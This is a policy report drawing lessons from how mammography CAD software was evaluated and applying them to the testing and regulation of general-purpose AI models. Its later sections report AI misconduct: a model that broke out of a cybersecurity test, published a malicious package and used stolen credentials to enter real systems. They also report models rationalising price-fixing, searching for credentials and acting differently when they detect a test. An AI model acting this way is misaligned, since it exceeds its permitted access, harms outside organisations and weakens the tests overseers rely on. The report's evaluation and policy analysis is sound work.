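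Silent running hides the model's output from readers, so it cannot show whether they would dismiss correct marks or rely on the absence of marks. It is still a good first stage, and Kadoury and colleagues require it before any model's results appear on a doctor's screen. The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output points to something urgent.

#### Before and after

Comparing a clinic with its own past controls for lasting differences between clinics, such as the kinds of women they serve. But the effect of a new scanner or radiologist can still be mistaken for an effect of the software.

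Researchers can reduce this problem by following clinics without the software over the same period. Suppose recalls rise from 10% to 12% in clinics that adopt AI and from 10% to 11% in clinics that don't. If researchers looked only at the clinics with AI, they would attribute a rise of two percentage points to it. Subtracting the rise in the other clinics leaves one. This removes trends that both groups share, but clinics that chose to adopt AI may also have been changing in other ways, and the subtraction doesn't remove the effects of those changes.

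To allow for Nishikawa's first-year rise, researchers should also report the first and later screening rounds separately and track tumour size and stage in both.

#### Linking records to a cancer registry

A woman who finds a lump after a normal mammogram may go to a different hospital. Unless somebody matches the screening records with a cancer registry, the clinic that screened her will count her as healthy. Registry linkage corrects this error in any of the study designs, and it made the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium studies of CAD possible.

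The registry also needs a record of what the radiologist used. Fenton's 2007 study recorded CAD use by clinic, not by mammogram, and one of the seven clinics used CAD for only 80% of its screenings. If every clinic did the same and researchers assumed they always used CAD, a real effect would appear a fifth smaller, and researchers would need about 56% more cancers to detect it. Clinics should therefore record, for each mammogram, the software version, the threshold, and whether the radiologist saw the output before or after making a first decision.

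#### Staggered rollout in random order

A health service that wants to introduce AI everywhere can still learn from the order in which clinics receive it:

1. All the clinics begin without AI and record their results.
2. Every few months, a random draw decides which clinics start using it.
3. By the end, every clinic has AI.
4. At each date, researchers compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting.

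In a stepped-wedge trial, clinics receive the software in random order, and at each date those that have it are compared with those still waiting. The random order removes the bias from keen or well-funded clinics adopting first, and the comparison at each date removes the effect of general trends. This design suits a programme that could not install the software everywhere at once.

A stepped rollout needs more women than a trial that randomises individuals, because women at the same clinic share radiologists and equipment. A rough correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cancers at each clinic and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a clinic are. With 50 cancers per clinic and a *ρ* of 0.01, the study needs about 50% more cancers. The health service also has to leave enough time between the last steps to count interval cancers before the women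 in the waiting group move to AI at their next screen.

#### Randomising patients or readers

MASAI used a computer to randomly assign each woman to screening with or without AI, so the two groups should differ only by chance. This removes the selection bias that complicated PRAIM.

Even so, the same radiologists usually read scans from both groups, so any loss of skill from working with AI would worsen their unaided readings and inflate AI's apparent benefit. Researchers can avoid this by randomising radiologists or whole clinics, so that some keep reading without AI throughout. But randomising fewer units makes chance differences between the groups more likely, so the study needs many clinics.

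For a new mammography tool, a sensible order would be to run it silently at each site, without showing clinicians its output, then conduct a randomised trial or a staggered rollout with registry linkage, and then monitor it less intensively. Where nobody planned a trial or staggered rollout, a before-and-after comparison is acceptable and much better than nothing. Its results deserve more trust if several regions that introduced the tool at different times find the same effect.

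### Objections to waiting for outcomes

#### Software changes faster than trials

MASAI's interval cancer results came out almost five years after the trial began, and by then Transpara's maker had a newer version of the software. A company can reasonably object that regulators would always be judging an old product.

A health service can evaluate each new version of an AI system by continuing to randomise a small share of screenings. Each version then enters the same comparison, and researchers can pool the results of versions that perform alike. Researchers can also test a new version on stored mammograms from the trial, whose outcomes are now known. These mammograms have to include interval cancers, on which the newer version of Transpara did no better than the older one.

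Such a test is enough for an update that keeps the same display and threshold and changes few results. If the update shows readers more marks, or shows them earlier, readers may behave differently, and researchers should measure their behaviour again. A company that rejects every result about an earlier version should explain why its clearance, which may rest on an even older version, still counts.

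#### Small hospitals cannot afford it

Monitoring takes equipment and staff. Kadoury's software is free, but each hospital must connect it to its own systems and have a graphics processor with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Six hospitals had installed it, but only two were using it on new patients. Soliman notes that community hospitals often lack the money and the physicists that academic centres use for such checks.

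The number of cancers a clinic sees, as well as money, limits what it can monitor. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year will see about 27 cancers. Even if it tracked every woman perfectly, it could reliably detect a year-to-year change in sensitivity only if the change was at least about 30 percentage points, so monitoring its own sensitivity would waste money. It can monitor its recall rate, where a change of about 1.7 points would show up within a year, and check that the software is receiving the right images.

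A national registry should pool results from many clinics, so that small hospitals only have to send in a few standard items for each examination instead of running their own studies. Makers and insurers should pay most of the cost, since voluntary schemes give them little reason to take part. Abulibdeh and colleagues list misaligned financial incentives among the barriers to better trials, along with the predicate system and the difficulty of organising research at many centres.

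The cost is also modest compared with what insurers spend on a widely used tool. PRISM, the American trial of mammography AI, has $16 million for about 400,000 women, or $40 each. At that rate, a study with Fenton's 750,000 mammograms would cost about $30 million. If the estimate of more than $400 million a year is right, the United States was spending that much on CAD roughly every four weeks. Trials have different expenses, so this is only a guide to scale.

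#### Delay withholds a benefit

If AI works, delaying it could do serious harm. In the MASAI trial, women screened with AI had about two fewer interval cancers per 10,000, so delaying it for a million women could mean about 200 more. But the difference in MASAI could be due to chance, and a programme that adopts AI without a comparison group will not find out whether it was.

Paying for a tool while collecting evidence avoids much of the conflict. Medicare uses the name "coverage with evidence development" for arrangements of this kind. For mammography AI, it could work like this:

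1. The insurer pays for a fixed period, and only at clinics that report their results and take part in a comparison.
2. Before the first payment, the insurer, the maker and independent researchers agree on the main measure, the smallest benefit worth paying for and the date of the analysis.
3. If the results show that benefit, the payment becomes permanent. If they rule it out, or the data never arrive, the payment ends without anyone having to vote on it.

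The automatic end is important. The CAD payment had none and continued for years after large studies had found no clear benefit. The British plan for prostate tools also sets a time limit, though two years may be long enough to learn how the tools affect diagnosis but too short to learn how patients fare in the long run.

This approach has drawbacks. The clinics that join may be larger and better organised than the rest, so women elsewhere may get the tool later and the results may not apply to them. Insurers could reduce both problems by paying small clinics extra for reporting. A tool that could do serious harm quickly should still have to pass a trial first, because a registry would reveal the harm only after many people had suffered it.

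### When to suspend and when to withdraw

A hospital can suspend mammography software within minutes, because radiologists can read mammograms without it. Good reasons to suspend it, even without proof of harm, include a run of failed jobs, marks on the wrong patient's images, a sudden jump in recalls or an unexplained change in the input. In Kadoury's system, a model that breaches the fairness limits goes back to silent running, and if nobody can fix the problem, the hospital returns to the previous version.

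Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management separates three decisions: overriding the software in one case, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to switch on again.

Alarm thresholds also need to allow for chance variation. If a hospital checks a measure every month and investigates any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it waits for two such months in a row, the chance falls below 3%, but a real problem takes longer to confirm. A single crash or patient mix-up should be enough to trigger an investigation.

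Withdrawing a product, or ending payment for it, affects every clinic and needs stronger evidence. Any of the following should be enough:

- The results rule out the smallest worthwhile benefit, because even the favourable end of the confidence interval falls short of it.
- Harm is clear, and no benefit large enough to justify it has appeared by the agreed date.
- A tool that is meant to save work turns out to be worse than ordinary reading by more than the margin set beforehand.
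- The maker has not supplied the promised evidence on time and has no good reason.

If the FDA and Medicare had agreed in 1998 that CAD had to raise sensitivity by at least two percentage points, they could have judged later studies against that threshold. Fenton's 2007 results showed a clear rise in recalls but did not rule out a gain in sensitivity that large, so the agencies should have limited new installations to clinics willing to join a larger study. By 2015, the favourable end of Lehman's confidence interval was a gain of about one point, below the threshold, and the 2011 study had found no clear change either. Because the women with and without CAD were not perfectly comparable, a regulator might have given the makers a short period to produce better evidence. If they did not produce it, the payment and the claim of better detection should have ended.

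Clinics could still have kept the software to speed up reading, provided the makers showed that it saved time and that radiologists using it missed no more cancers than before.

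## General-purpose AI: tests before release and evidence from use, 2023–2026

The FDA judged screening CAD by its one intended use, but people use a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, for tasks as different as writing software, planning experiments and getting medical advice. No single outcome, like interval cancers, would therefore show whether the model does more good than harm. Developers and governments have relied heavily on tests before release, and several groups have proposed turning those tests into a formal approval process like the FDA's.

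### How developers test a model before release

Developers commonly use four kinds of test:

- Question sets, or benchmarks, which compare a model's written answers with those of experts.
- Practical tasks on a computer. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into another machine and retrieve a secret piece of text.
- Audits of behaviour, which look for deception, recklessness and similar faults in staged situations.
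- Uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with or without the model's help.

In the terms used earlier for CAD, a question set measures the software's accuracy, while an uplift study is closer to a reader study. For the computer tasks, testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them.

Outside organisations, including contractors and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, also run tests. The developer usually publishes the main results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. These reports can include unfavourable findings. The American company Anthropic, for example, has reported that one Claude model made excuses for fixing prices in a business exercise, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical, and that another searched a computer for users' credentials.

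For *Under the radar* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed the literature on such tests and interviewed developers, testers and academics. It concluded that the tests are useful but cannot establish on their own that a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

### Approval on the FDA's pattern

The Ada Lovelace Institute had already proposed a stricter system in 2023. *Safe before sale*, which draws on interviews with 20 experts, argues that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III medical devices and that their risks may be just as severe. It recommends requiring developers to prove a model's safety to a regulator before selling it, with outside audits and continued monitoring after release. High-risk applications built on the model could need a second approval.

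*Certified Safe* (2024) works out such a process in more detail, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to train the model. It describes the model, the abilities it expects and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
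3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

*Certified Safe* begins with the history of the FDA's powers. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. The company had tested the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe.

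This is a good argument for testing before sale, but screening CAD shows its limits. The ImageChecker was a Class III device and passed the kind of review these proposals are modeled on. A toxicity test would have stopped the poisonous medicine, and doctors noticed the deaths within about a month. CAD's tests did not cover how radiologists responded to its marks, and its failures were far harder to trace.

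The proposal acknowledges a similar weakness. Its main challenges include writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each. It also warns that a company might use an unapproved model internally, and that computing power may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, argues that the FDA's approach works best for a particular application, which testers can check for safety and effectiveness. For the underlying model, it may be impossible to identify all the potential harms in advance. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide. But it also sees an advantage in the FDA's approach, which tests both whether a product works and whether it does harm. Premarket tests failed to predict the benefit even of CAD, a narrow application,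 so testing a general-purpose model before release is probably harder than the institute suggests.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that compliance could cost so much that only large companies can afford it, and that a regulator may depend on those companies for expertise.

### Where American legislation stands

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring approval, but the proposals became much stronger during 2026. In June, a draft bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, called for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government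 to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Three bills were under discussion at the start of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

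| Bill | Who would test models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without a licence |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

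None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SI Force, a White House body, has also told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

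All three bills focus on testing models and blocking dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability could work well for a break-in that investigators can trace to a particular model. It would do much less about a small rise in ordinary mistakes, for the same reason that women with missed cancers did not complain about CAD.

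### Biology: strong written answers, little help in the laboratory

One reason for strict control is the fear that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Advanced models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory methods and troubleshooting, according to work cited in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Hong and colleagues studied whether this ability would help novices do real laboratory work.

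Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and AI. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked, without instructions, on five tasks that together imitated the steps for making a virus.

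Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Based on written tests alone, one might have expected the AI group to do much better. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The result offers limited reassurance because so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. There were also signs that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When the researchers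 pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

Participants' activity records help explain the gap. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and a novice might not notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

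Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Demand for a tool can therefore grow among people who haven't used it even as its users become less convinced that it helps.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that AI could do. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and newer models and specialised tools may help novices more.

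### Coding: far more code, somewhat more software

AI coding tools are a clearer example of a gain that shrinks before the final result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It combined GitHub's public data with records of AI use and compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier.

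The table gives the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review (pull requests) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

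Saved code changes rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that still depends on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor replacement for scarce human work.

A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit can be. Suppose that final output depends equally on the code produced, *C*, and the human work needed to turn it into a product, *H*, and that both equal 1 before AI. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is

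*output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

If *C* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26%. The calculation assumes equal weights, but it shows why a better coding model can have little further effect if people have no more time to check its work.

It is also unclear whether the additional software reached many users. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A larger share of new apps had hardly any users. Either many of these apps were poor or people needed more time to discover them, and the data could not show which.

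These figures do not come from a randomised trial, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which agentic coding tools reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19%, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40%. Still, 30% more releases would be a substantial gain, and CAD never produced anything comparable in ordinary clinics. Judging the tools by lines of code would greatly exaggerate their value, but it would also be wrong to conclude that they have none.

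### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside contractor. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

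In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic's researchers restarted the model at several points in the transcript and made this evidence clearer, its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

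Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. The testers had also removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic estimates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But the configuration mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

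Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has now added one. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

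This apparent progress is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore cannot show how often the same models would act that way in a real system. Anthropic says that designing tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

### How far the comparison with CAD goes

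The biology and coding results resemble what happened when radiologists dismissed CAD's correct marks. A model may be able to solve a laboratory problem, but a novice has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong reply and carry out the procedure by hand. For both kinds of software, a developer can cheaply test whether it can produce correct output, but learns little from that about how well people will use it.

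In both cases, people also adopted the tools faster than researchers measured their effects. Demirer and colleagues used developers from a year earlier for comparison, partly because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. Wide use is better evidence for coding tools than it was for CAD, because a programmer can often see within minutes whether the code runs. But an individual programmer can't tell whether the public is getting more useful software.

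The comparison with cancer screening is weaker when a regulator has to choose which outcomes to measure. A screening programme can count recalls and advanced cancers. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would need separate studies of coding, medical advice, fraud and many other uses, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

General-purpose models also change faster than CAD software did, so an evaluation of one may be out of date before anyone has analysed the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during Hong's eight-week trial. CAD companies updated their products too, but the software radiologists used in 2005 did the same job as in 1998.

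Another difference is that CAD software could not distinguish a test from ordinary work, so it would mark the same mammogram the same way in both, and only the radiologists might behave differently. A general-purpose model may itself behave differently if it detects signs of a test. Even thousands of runs in an obvious simulation would then be unreliable evidence, because they would all have the same flaw.

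The most important difference is how bad the worst outcome could be. Researchers took years to find that CAD had caused unnecessary recalls, but clinics could then have switched it off, whereas nobody could undo a pandemic started with an AI model's help. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes three billion uses without a single case to show that a harm happens in fewer than one use in a billion. If the true rate were one in a billion, that many uses would produce about three cases on average. Learning from use may be acceptable for minor software faults, but not for harms that cause mass deaths.

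### The case for stricter gates

For harms like these, regulators have to rely more on tests before release than they did for CAD, even though the tests are imperfect. The 3/*n* rule also limits what test runs can show about rare failures, but regulators can partly avoid this problem by testing what a model can do instead of how often it misbehaves. If experts cannot get useful help with a weapon from a model with no safeguards, a novice is unlikely to get any.

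Errors in the written biology tests are also easier to accept than those in CAD's tests, which overstated a benefit and led to unnecessary recalls for women. The biology tests may overstate a danger, and relying on them would then cause a delay or some unnecessary restrictions. That would be a real loss, particularly if the model would have helped patients or researchers, but restrictions can usually be lifted later.

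Some serious harms also happen before a product reaches the public. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in its own evaluations, and one involved a research model for internal use. No study of customers would have found them in time. These incidents support the SAFE AI Act's plan to test models before companies use them internally, and *Certified Safe*'s argument for controls during training, when someone could already steal the model. Senator Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, makes a related case in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for a law that places independent monitors inside every company.

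Tests before release can still miss dangers, because testers may not bring out everything a model can do, and new tools can make the same model more capable after it has passed. In the Anthropic incidents, the tests understated a danger, which is the opposite of the warning from the biology trial. A regulator should therefore describe approval as a finding about particular risks under particular conditions. Otherwise customers may read much more into it, as radiologists could easily have done with CAD's labels.

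### The case for gradual release

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less faith in controlling the models. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, there is time to introduce AI in stages and correct mistakes. The small rise in software releases is consistent with their view.

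Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, an approval process that covers a few American companies would miss many of them. They want a broad set of defences and regard resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm, as the most neglected. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders, and hospitals can keep usable backups of their records. These precautions help whichever model an attacker uses, even if no test predicted the attack.

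They also plan to measure specific benefits and harms, and to test AI on long, open-ended tasks as well as on ones that are easy to score. In an early test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that advanced AI agents had written.

A weakness of gradual release is that it relies on early harms being survivable and noticeable. That is reasonable for poor medical advice or faulty code, because a health service or company could release a model in stages and stop if things got worse. Blocking every model until someone had proved its benefits would prevent anyone from collecting the evidence.

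The assumption is much less safe for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths. A regulator should require capability tests and working safeguards before even a limited release of such a model, and resilience is still necessary in case the tests are wrong. The argument for strict requirements before release is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the file of numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. Once other people have copied the file, the developer cannot withdraw the model, whatever later measurements show.
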